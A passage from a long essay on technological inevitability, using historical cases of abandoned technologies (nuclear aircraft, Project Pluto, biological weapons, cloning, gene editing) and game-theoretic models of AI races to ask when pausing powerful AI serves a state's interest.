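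He explains this by selection among societies. Any society can ignore a new technology for a while, but pressure to adopt it grows once a rival has used it to become richer or stronger. Even rare wars can have this effect, because governments anticipate them and adapt beforehand. Selection therefore limits what societies can do in the long run without dictating each decision.

Scale is the main scope condition on determinism, which holds better over long periods and large areas than over a few years in one country. A small calculation shows why. Suppose two states start with equal economies, and one adopts a technology that makes its economy grow one per cent a year faster than the other's. After *t* years its economy is 1.01ᵗ times as large as its rival's, which makes it about a tenth larger after ten years, twice as large after 70 and ten times as large after 230. If the technology added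 ten per cent a year instead, the adopter's economy would be twice as large in a little over seven years. How long a state can abstain depends on the size of the advantage, which the theory doesn't specify.

Dafoe's best case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in 1603, the government brought gunmaking under central control and kept most foreigners out. The Japanese went on owning and making some guns, so Dafoe's claim that they lost the technology of firearms goes too far, but they did fall far behind Europe. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and heavy cannon and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. Within 15 years the shogunate had fallen, and its successors rushed to import Western industry and weapons.

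Japan's restraint lasted for more than two centuries, although supporters of Dafoe's theory can point out that it ended as soon as a stronger power insisted. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, observed that the sea helped, since a country on the Asian steppe would have had to worry about invasion much sooner. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although warnings about falling behind an adversary still carry weight in domestic politics. Even if his theory is entirely correct, two governments could still keep a ten-year pause.

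Military writers often assume something stronger. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, argues that military historians can slip into determinism without noticing, and that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative. Some companies now state the stronger view openly. The company Mechanize argued in an essay that full automation is inevitable and that people do not control the path of technology. Luke Drago, writing for the Cosmos Institute in October 2025, objected that this excuses anyone who speeds up a harmful technology. Dafoe's answer to such complaints is that people who want to change history need an accurate idea of where that will be hard. Both points seem right, but neither shows how hard it will be in a given case.

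### Grace's list of slowed technologies

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, listed technologies that she guessed were valuable but that had progressed much more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate) and human cloning. Another example is vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

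Economic incentives can also be weak when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious attempt to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939. In 1930, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses. Grace argues that if such a large reward could go unclaimed for 11 years, economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

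Most of the cases on her list are delays, and some of those were local. France banned fracking in 2011 while the United States used it to become the world's largest gas producer, and France now buys some of that gas. In 1974, biologists agreed to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genes spliced from different organisms). They met at Asilomar in California the next year to write safety rules, and then resumed the experiments. By 1982 a company was selling insulin made with the technique. These cases are good evidence that people can slow a valuable technology down, which is all that a pause requires, but not that a technology will stay unused everywhere.

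Grace's more basic argument is that a superintelligence has no value to its builder if it would probably destroy whoever switched it on, so competition gives nobody a reason to build it. People might still build it by mistake, or because they disagreed about the danger. Grace later put such disagreements into payoff tables. How strong the competitive pressure is therefore depends on what the competitors believe about the danger.

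### Nuclear-powered aircraft and missiles

Maas went further than Grace and looked for technologies that people had abandoned altogether. One was the nuclear-powered aircraft. In 1946 the US Army Air Forces began studying a bomber powered by a reactor. Bombers at the time could not fly from American soil to the Soviet Union and back without refuelling, whereas a nuclear-powered one could in principle stay in the air for days, out of reach of a surprise attack.

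In a jet engine, burning fuel heats compressed air, which rushes out of the back and pushes the aircraft forward. A reactor can heat the air instead, and in 1956 engineers in Idaho ran a turbojet this way on the ground. Protecting the crew from radiation was difficult because an aircraft has to lift its shielding, while a submarine can carry hundreds of tonnes of it because water supports the weight. Between 1955 and 1957 the Air Force tested shielding by flying a modified B-36 bomber 47 times with a working reactor on board. The crew sat in a compartment of about 11 tonnes, lined with lead and rubber, and ordinary engines powered every flight.

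In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was already flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. The report was false, but supporters of the American programme used it to demand more money. President Eisenhower was not persuaded, and in March 1961 President Kennedy cancelled the project after 15 years and about a billion dollars (more than ten billion in today's money). Kennedy told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect. By then the United States had long-range missiles, missile submarines and tankers that could refuel bombers in flight. The Soviet Union flew a reactor on a Tu-95 bomber in 1961 and abandoned its own programme a few years later.

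Both rivals stopped without a treaty, at a time of intense competition. This is weaker evidence against the inevitability claim than it looks, because cheaper weapons could do the same job and the aircraft had lost most of its purpose. People who believe the claim would still expect governments to drop a technology once something better came along.

The nuclear ramjet missile is a harder case for the claim, because its engine worked. The missile was to fly low at about three times the speed of sound and drop hydrogen bombs on a series of targets. Its speed would force air into the engine without a compressor, and it had no crew to shield from radiation. In May 1964, Project Pluto ran a full-size reactor engine in Nevada for five minutes at about 500 megawatts. The Pentagon cancelled the project that July, after spending about $260 million. Ordinary ballistic missiles were faster and harder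 to stop. The ramjet would also have spread radiation over any allied country on its route, nobody had found a safe place to test the missile, and some officials worried that the Soviet Union would build one in reply. Maas attributes the decision to risks and treaty commitments, but the availability of ballistic missiles probably mattered at least as much.

Russia later abandoned this restraint. In March 2018 President Putin announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik, and in October 2025 Russia reported that one had flown 14,000 kilometres. Russia said it wanted the missile to get around American missile defences, which became a concern long after Pluto ended. Bostrom's conjecture allows for this, since a capability that nobody wants in one decade can become attractive in another. Even so, more than half a century passed between the end of Pluto and Putin's announcement,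 and the United States lost nothing in that time by not having the missile.

### Biological weapons

The American biological weapons programme began in 1943. By the 1960s it had a factory, a stockpile and an annual budget of tens of millions of dollars. In trials over the Pacific, aircraft released germs that infected caged monkeys many kilometres downwind. Experts advising the United Nations estimated in 1969 that attacking civilians would cost about $2,000 per square kilometre with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons and $1 with biological ones.

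On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons. He limited research to defence and ordered the Army to destroy its stocks, and a few months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things make. He had both military and political reasons. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and poorer countries might learn from its research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon also wanted credit for a peaceful gesture during the Vietnam War, and the public was angry about chemical and biological testing after a nerve agent killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968.

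The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of laboratories with a civilian cover. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of the laboratories, defected to Britain in 1989 and described what he knew. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

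Mistrust helped keep the Soviet biological weapons program going. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote after his defection that he had long assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured the former American sites and found that they had not made weapons for years. Inspections in the 1970s might have removed that excuse, though Soviet leaders might have continued anyway.

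The usual argument about competition is that if one side declines a technology, its rival will go ahead and the side that declined will be weaker. The first part fits this history, since the United States gave up biological weapons and the Soviet Union went ahead with them in secret, on a huge scale. The second part does not fit, because as far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union gained no military or diplomatic advantage from them. The United States did not go back to making biological weapons when it learned of the Soviet program. It could safely hold back because it had nuclear weapons, which is the strongest reason for caution in applying the case to AI. A state that gave up powerful AI might have no comparable weapon to fall back on.

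### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Companies and scientists have restrained themselves in reproductive biology, where no army was involved. In February 1997 researchers in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. She was the only live lamb from 277 attempts. Many countries soon banned the cloning of babies, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly called for a ban in a nonbinding declaration. The United States never passed a federal ban. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, but no one is known to have cloned a person.

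Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, so the person's descendants can inherit the change. It became much easier after 2012, when scientists showed they could use CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, to cut DNA at a chosen place. An international summit concluded in December 2015 that it would be irresponsible to use the method for a pregnancy until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. That month the US Congress barred the country's drug regulator from considering any trial of heritable gene editing.

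In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, partly because doctors already had simple ways of protecting the girls from their father's infection. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, although China could have treated him as a pioneer in a contest with America.

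Grace considers human genetic modification an especially good example because countries have barely pursued it, even though it would make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. The benefit is less certain than she suggests. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Intelligence and similar traits depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so nobody yet knows how to improve them much by editing. A government that tried would also wait 20 years or more for results, so the selection Dafoe describes would be slow even if the technology worked well.

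The restraint on embryo editing is also fairly recent, and it may be weakening. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. For a decade, though, the larger gene-editing companies worked on treatments for existing patients, which make changes that their children do not inherit. Having this profitable and respectable alternative surely made it easier for the companies to avoid editing embryos.

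### Were the abandoned technologies simply poor ones?

In each of these cases, someone can argue that the technology was not worth having. Grace herself notes that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may just not be useful. If this is generally true, states and firms have mostly given up technologies that were of little use to them, which would be weak evidence that they would give up AI, which is already useful.

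The first of Maas's two replies is that many cases are hidden. People remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, but proposals that nobody carried out get little attention. His Verfassungsblog survey includes Edward Teller's idea for a ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It also includes "death dust", radioactive material for poisoning territory, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. Maas wrote elsewhere that his longlist had about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further study. He suspects the true number is higher.

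That may be so, but a longer list would not show how often restraint happens. Measuring that would also require counting the technologies that states considered and then built. Many forgotten proposals were bad ideas, so finding more of them might make restraint look less impressive.

Maas's second reply is that historians misread the motives. When a state gives up a technology because of cost, risk or moral concern, people later assume that it could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced for it. This does happen, but people can also make the opposite mistake and blame attitudes for a failure that had technical causes. Maas attributed the decline of early electric cars in America partly to a view of petrol cars as more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel, a reader of the survey, found this deeply implausible and pointed to the batteries, whose energy density rose about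 fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Regardless of its image, an electric car of 1910 was much worse than a modern one.

Nuclear weapons are the best test because they are clearly useful. Maas reports that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) found that 31 countries had at least explored the possibility of a programme and that ten acquired deliverable weapons. Summaries of his paper put the number that launched a weapons programme at 16 or 17.

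By these figures, about two-thirds of the countries that explored the bomb never got it, but about six in ten of those that launched a programme succeeded. The claim that most programmes were abandoned is therefore true only if early exploration counts as a programme. The difference suggests that restraint is much easier before a state has committed money and prestige. Outside powers also forced or pressed some states to stop. Iraq's programme ended after its defeat in 1991 and the inspections that followed, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to end theirs.

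The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 only partly explains why states have held back from nuclear weapons. The history site Bunk describes it in its early years as "more signal than barrier", without effective verification, and lists six states with active weapons programmes that stayed outside it: Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Four of the six went on to build bombs, though South Africa dismantled its own as white rule was ending. Argentina and Brazil, which had been rivals, stopped before building any and agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites, so each could check that the other had given up the weapon too.

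These examples refute the strong form of the objection, but not the weaker claim that states rarely give up a useful weapon without a substitute, such as an ally's protection, another weapon or a rival's verified promise. In most of the military cases above, the state had a substitute of this kind.

In *No True Scotland* (2026), one of a series of essays on the history of technology, Maas answers critics who dismiss examples from premodern societies because those were not "real" technological civilisations. He warns that anyone who can discard inconvenient cases this easily has a theory that no evidence could refute. He had already replied to claims that such cases concern frivolous technologies, that local resources and needs explain them, or that they were dead ends. He thinks the best version of the objection is that only the technologies leading to the Industrial Revolution matter, because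 capitalism has driven invention along narrower paths since then. He answers that historians still disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, so nobody can say with confidence which earlier technologies led to it.

His warning about unfalsifiable theories applies to weapons too. If the only evidence that a weapon was poor is that a state abandoned it, no abandoned weapon can count against the inevitability claim. The essay is less persuasive on how much premodern cases should count. Modern governments face rivals that can copy their inventions within months, so the paths ancient societies took are weak evidence about what modern governments will choose.

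### Features that AI lacks

Maas names several features that seem to have helped states give up technologies on their own, but he finds them weak or missing in AI. One is a long and uncertain development path with no profitable use along the way. The nuclear aircraft, for example, had no use until it could fly, so each year's budget was another chance to cancel it. AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next, and this has become far more true since Maas wrote in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release.

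Another is control by a single institution. Kennedy and Nixon could each end a programme because the government was paying for all of it. Many companies in several countries develop AI, mostly with private money, so no president can cancel it by cutting government funding. Maas also thought that public aversion, which has done a lot to hold back human cloning, was weaker for AI. He added that AI lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible, which is a problem for current AI agreements.

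He does see some openings for governments, which could change how policymakers think about AI, alter the interests of the institutions that build it, or redirect investment in the hardware it needs. Gene editing is also somewhat encouraging, because it had profitable uses from early on and scientists still mostly refrained from one of them, implanting edited embryos. They could do so because that is clearly different from treating a patient, and a regulator can tell when a clinic has done it. A similar line is harder to draw for a technology as thoroughly dual-use as AI.

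## 2013 to 2026: models of an AI race and when stopping serves a state's own interest

Every rival would have a reason to build powerful AI first if it were certain to be safe, but none would if it were certain to destroy its builder. Since 2013, philosophers, economists and policy analysts have used game theory to model the cases in between. They have had to assume most of their inputs, because nobody has measured the chance of a disaster or the value of winning. The models are therefore poor forecasts, but they show what someone has to believe to conclude that stopping would be against a state's interest.

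### Safety as a handicap

The best-known early model is in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that was published in a journal in 2016. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

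A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning, as opposed to losing to an equally careful rival, is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is the extra risk *ε* in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in *n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, so that

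*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or *s* = 1 if this comes to more than 1. With two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, each team settles on *s* = ½, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If *µ* is 2, skill counts for more and recklessness for less, and the chance of disaster falls to zero. With five teams instead of two, it goes back up to 60 per cent.

Disaster becomes more likely when the teams know more about their capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is *Δ*/*e* (up to 1), where *Δ* is its lead over the second team and *e* is the level of enmity, so a leader that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions. For two bitter enemies with *µ* = 2, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when each knows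 both. At half the enmity, the last two figures fall to 19 and 23 per cent.

The name "enmity" is slightly misleading, because *e* also depends on how much a team fears a disaster. It equals how much worse losing is than winning, divided by how much worse a disaster is than winning. A team that hates its rival but thinks a disaster would be a hundred times as bad as losing has an *e* of 0.01, and two such teams would take full precautions in almost any conditions.

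The model assumes that there is a race and that somebody always builds the AI. A team can be careful, but it cannot decline to compete. Armstrong and colleagues show how dangerous a race could be if the inevitability claim were true, but they do not test whether it is true.

### Grace's payoff tables

Grace included the option of not building in her 2022 essay on slowing AI. She began with an ordinary arms race, in which each side that builds loses 1, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. A lone builder therefore gains 9, and the other side loses 10. If both build, each loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by building whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither built.

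She then added a chance *p* that everything goes wrong if anyone builds, which costs both sides 10. The payoffs become:

- A lone builder gets −1 + 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 9 − 20*p*.
- If both build, each gets −1 − 10*p*.
- A side that abstains alone gets −10, because it loses 10 either to the disaster or to its rival.
- If neither builds, both get 0.

If its rival abstains, a side does better by building when 9 − 20*p* is above zero, which means that *p* is below 45 per cent. If its rival builds, it does better by building when −1 − 10*p* is above −10, which means that *p* is below 90 per cent. Below 45 per cent, each side should build whatever the other does, and above 90 per cent neither should build. Between those percentages, each side should do the same as the other. For example, the table below shows the results at 50 per cent, with side A's first.

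| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Game theorists call this a coordination game. If both sides are building, neither can gain by stopping alone, so that outcome is stable. Both sides abstaining is also stable, and better for both. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is for both to build. In a coordination game, mistrust is the only obstacle to both abstaining, so inspections could be enough to sustain a treaty.

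Other models have the same three zones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far AI is ahead of it. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, only a version of restraint is stable when it is high, and both are stable in the middle range. The firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so any concern for the rest of humanity would make restraint easier. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also found that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

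The fact that companies and governments are going as fast as they can doesn't show that going fast is good for them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She also imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city can't learn what is inside its own horse by watching its neighbours pull theirs. People use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss negotiation as hopeless, but Grace points out that both arguments require the incentives of a race, not just racing behaviour.

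### How bad a disaster, and how much trust

Grace's thresholds look high, since few people put the chance of disaster at 45 per cent. She says her numbers are made up, and they make a disaster only as bad as losing to the rival. If a disaster counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, the lower threshold drops from 45 per cent to about 8 per cent. The upper one stays at 90 per cent, because a state that abstains alone would still suffer its rival's disaster.

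A general formula appears in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher. If winning is worth *W* and a disaster costs *D*, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when the chance of disaster exceeds

*W*/(*W* + *D*)

Grace's essay is a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence cannot work for AGI unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent, because building it and "firing" it are the same act. That threshold would be right only for someone who thought that winning was about as good as a disaster was bad. In Grace's table, a lone winner nets 9 and a lone builder loses 11 in a disaster, so building alone is worse than not building if the chance of disaster is above 9/20, or 45 per cent. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and at 99 times it is 1 per cent.

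As the essay notes, the threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose to a rival, but the amount of trust a pause needs does, so the threshold alone makes a pause sound easier than it is. Take Grace's table at a 50 per cent chance that the AI destroys everything, and suppose side A thinks there is a chance *q* that B will secretly build. A's expected payoff is −10*q* if it abstains and −6*q* − (1 − *q*), or −1 − 5*q*, if it builds. Building is better when *q* exceeds 20 per cent. So a government that accepts the 50 per cent risk and would much prefer a joint pause should still build if it thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that its rival is cheating.

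The more likely disaster is, the more risk of cheating A can accept and still pause. At a 50 per cent chance of disaster, A can tolerate a 20 per cent chance that B is cheating. This rises to 50 per cent when the chance of disaster is 60 per cent, and to 71 per cent when it is 70. A's tolerance falls if defeat would be worse. If a surviving lone builder could inflict a loss of 30 instead of 10, A's tolerance in the 50 per cent case would drop from 20 per cent to about 7. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the same essay, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement would be "extremely unstable" because breaking out would be so easy and so tempting. That instability is a much better objection to a pause than the claim that AI is a prisoner's dilemma.

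In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the situation a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, under these assumptions, a race also makes great-power war more likely, because a rival about to lose everything has reason to attack. They argue that it also risks losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy.

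*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a true prisoner's dilemma. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety is therefore less secure by definition, because the formula has no term for a disaster. The paper's better argument is that governments tend to deal with the nearer threat, and defeat by a rival looks immediate while the harm from misaligned AI lies in the future.

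### Two states choosing a moratorium

The most detailed model of the choice between states is Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause, and four quantities determine what is best for them:

- the capability gap, *Δ*, between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, *W*, from 0 (coming second is just as good) to 1 (winner takes all)
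- the cost of losing control, *C*, in multiples of the value of winning safely
- technological uncertainty, *σ*, where a low value means that the state with the lead almost always wins

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. They based this figure on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. A state that pauses takes full precautions and runs no such risk, but is less likely to win.

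Let *s* be the safety level of a racing state, here 0.85, and *L* a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, the state does better to pause as well when

*C* ≥ (*W*/(1 − *s*)) × (1 − exp(−(1 − *s*)/*σ*)) × *L* − 1

and if the rival races, it does better to pause when

*C* ≥ (*sW*/(1 − *s*)) × (exp((1 − *s*)/*σ*) − 1) × *L* − 1

Suppose the states are level (*L* = ½), the winner takes all, and *σ* is 0.1. The two thresholds are then 1.6 and 8.9. If losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). In between, they face the coordination game again (Trust).

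The fourth situation, Subversion, arises only when one state is ahead of the other. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning an even contest and *C* is 2, the leader does best to pause even if the laggard races, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard does best to race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. It would pause only if *C* were above 3.6.

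In this case the leader is right to hold back, even though the other side goes ahead, as the usual argument about competition predicts. The Soviet Union went ahead in much the same way with biological weapons after 1969. If the leader holds back, the chance of catastrophe is about 6 per cent (15 per cent of 38 per cent), compared with 15 per cent if both raced, and the leader still wins more often than not. Fudenberg and Koh's restrained firms behave similarly: the leader pauses while the follower keeps going until it catches up.

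The results depend heavily on the assumptions. For evenly matched states, lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 reduces the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8, so states would accept a joint pause much more readily. Lowering the risk from 15 to 5 per cent raises the threshold to 2.9. Even 2.9 is a low threshold for anyone who thinks losing control could mean extinction.

In this model, one of the two states eventually wins even if both pause, so the moratorium is closer to a very careful contest than to giving up superintelligence, which a state would accept more easily than a ban. The states also choose only once in the model, but a government that can reverse its decision the next year has more options, and so does its rival.

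### Three firms and a common rule

The companies that build frontier models compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs in one country during what Gan calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research at each stage but also prolongs exposure to each dangerous model.

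| | Share of computing spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule in the last row is the one that would be best for the three labs together, without counting harm to anyone else. The labs race anyway, for two reasons. Each would lose everything in a catastrophe, but ignores what the other two would lose. Each also wants a large commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. As a result, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger by 33 times as much as the labs would require if they decided jointly. Most of this effect comes from the prize. If arriving early did not help a lab to win it, takeoff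 would last 55 months, with a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe.

If only one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 per cent to 35, because they are still competing with each other. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule would bring. Requiring every lab to devote 25 per cent of its computing to safety instead of 5 lowers the risk only to 53.6 per cent, because racing labs respond by going faster. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1 per cent. Gan therefore expects the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

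All these figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements, not measurements. Gan also set the value of a head start so that the labs would choose to spend 50 per cent on capability, so the model offers an explanation of racing but is not evidence that labs will race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8 per cent. But surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Below about 12 per cent, Gan's explanation fails, because impatience and indifference to the other labs' losses would already make the labs race faster than he assumes.

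The 69-month figure also depends on the odd assumption that computing power keeps doubling every six months. Over 69 months it grows almost 3,000-fold, so by the end 0.06 per cent of a lab's computing power is more than all it had at the start. Somebody would have to keep paying for this expansion for nearly six years while AI models barely improved, and the labs' calculations don't include customers' payments. The model also has no foreign rival, so Trump, Vance and Johnson could accept every number in it and still say that the common rule would hand the lead to China.

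### What the leaders believe

Governments act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause and attracted over 30,000 signatures, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity, and the safety institutes that several governments set up in 2023 and 2024. This is good evidence about scientists and the public, but it is out of date for the American government. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's safety order in January 2025, and in a memorandum a year later Hegseth told officials to worry more about slowness than about imperfect alignment.

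Someone who defends the inevitability claim can therefore accept the mathematics and still argue that states will race because their leaders think the risk is low. On Grace's numbers this is a serious reply, because one optimistic side is enough to make both build. Suppose side A puts the chance of disaster at 50 per cent and side B puts it at 10. B builds whatever A does. A knows this and builds too, despite the risk it sees, because it expects a payoff of −6 from building and −10 from standing aside. A would stand aside only if it put the risk above 90 per cent. Convincing one government of the danger is thus not enough for a pause, and convincing the more optimistic one matters most.

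*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of disaster at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". By the essay's formula, a 10 per cent risk is enough for a stable pause if disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. But leaders may not see so large a difference. One reader commented on the essay that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying and living more or less for ever, which would make winning seem almost as good as disaster is bad.

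Even when the estimated risk is low, racing is not always the best response to a rival that is racing. In another of her 2022 models, Grace let each side divide its effort between speed and safety, with half of each side's safety work also protecting the other. She gave unaligned AI only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spent nothing on safety and was somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. The other side's best choice was still to put all its effort into safety and let the rival win, because this made the rival's AI half-safe. The result depends heavily on the rival being able and willing to use the safety work.

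### What rivals can see

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals adds to the danger, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy does. The results are compatible because openness helps when competitors have a slower pace to enforce, but is dangerous when nobody is trying to stop the race. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to anyone, so they can use the knowledge only to take more risk when the race is close. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a cheat by speeding up, but only if they can see the cheating. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive.

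Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

More competitors make trust harder. If a state faces five possible builders and is 95 per cent sure that each is not cheating, independently of the others, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one is. That is more than side A could tolerate in Grace's 50 per cent case. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Roussel and colleagues justify modelling only two players by arguing that the necessary chips and talent are highly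 concentrated. This is reasonable for 2026, but less so if the cost of building powerful AI falls.

### The time left and the size of the prize

At RAND, an American research organisation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a simple condition for telling the two games apart. Let *A* be the value of reaching AGI first, *B* the value of coming second, *x* the chance that a careful country beats one that races, and *c* the expected cost that both bear if either races. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

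(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game if the left side is smaller. Say that first place is worth 100, second place 40, and a careful country would beat a racing one 30 per cent of the time. Racing alone then gains a country 0.2 × 60, or 12. If the shared danger costs less than 12, each country races regardless.

Repeated play can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation for good. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the two countries choose again in every round until one of them reaches AGI, which ends the game. Joint restraint can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and if both countries do better in the meantime by being careful together than by racing together. As AGI gets closer, there is less future cooperation to lose, so the threat of losing it weakens. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared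 Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that racing is rational even for players who take shared ruin into account. It reports that inspections slow the race during development but add instability at the end, when one side might break out. As a remedy, it suggests a binding promise to share the winnings, which would make coming first less important.

The whole left side of RAND's condition depends on *A* − *B*, the gap between first and second place. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that cooperation would provide most of what people hope to gain from racing, at much lower risk. Abraham and colleagues combine the payoff from building AGI with the payoff from using it, but acknowledge that the two might differ, as they very probably would for armed forces. If a military needs years to reorganise around a new technology, a rival that builds it some months later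 may have lost little. If the value of second place in the example above rises from 40 to 70, the gain from racing alone falls from 12 to 6. A danger that was previously too small to justify restraint might then be large enough.

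## 2017 to 2021: Project Maven and theories of slow military adoption

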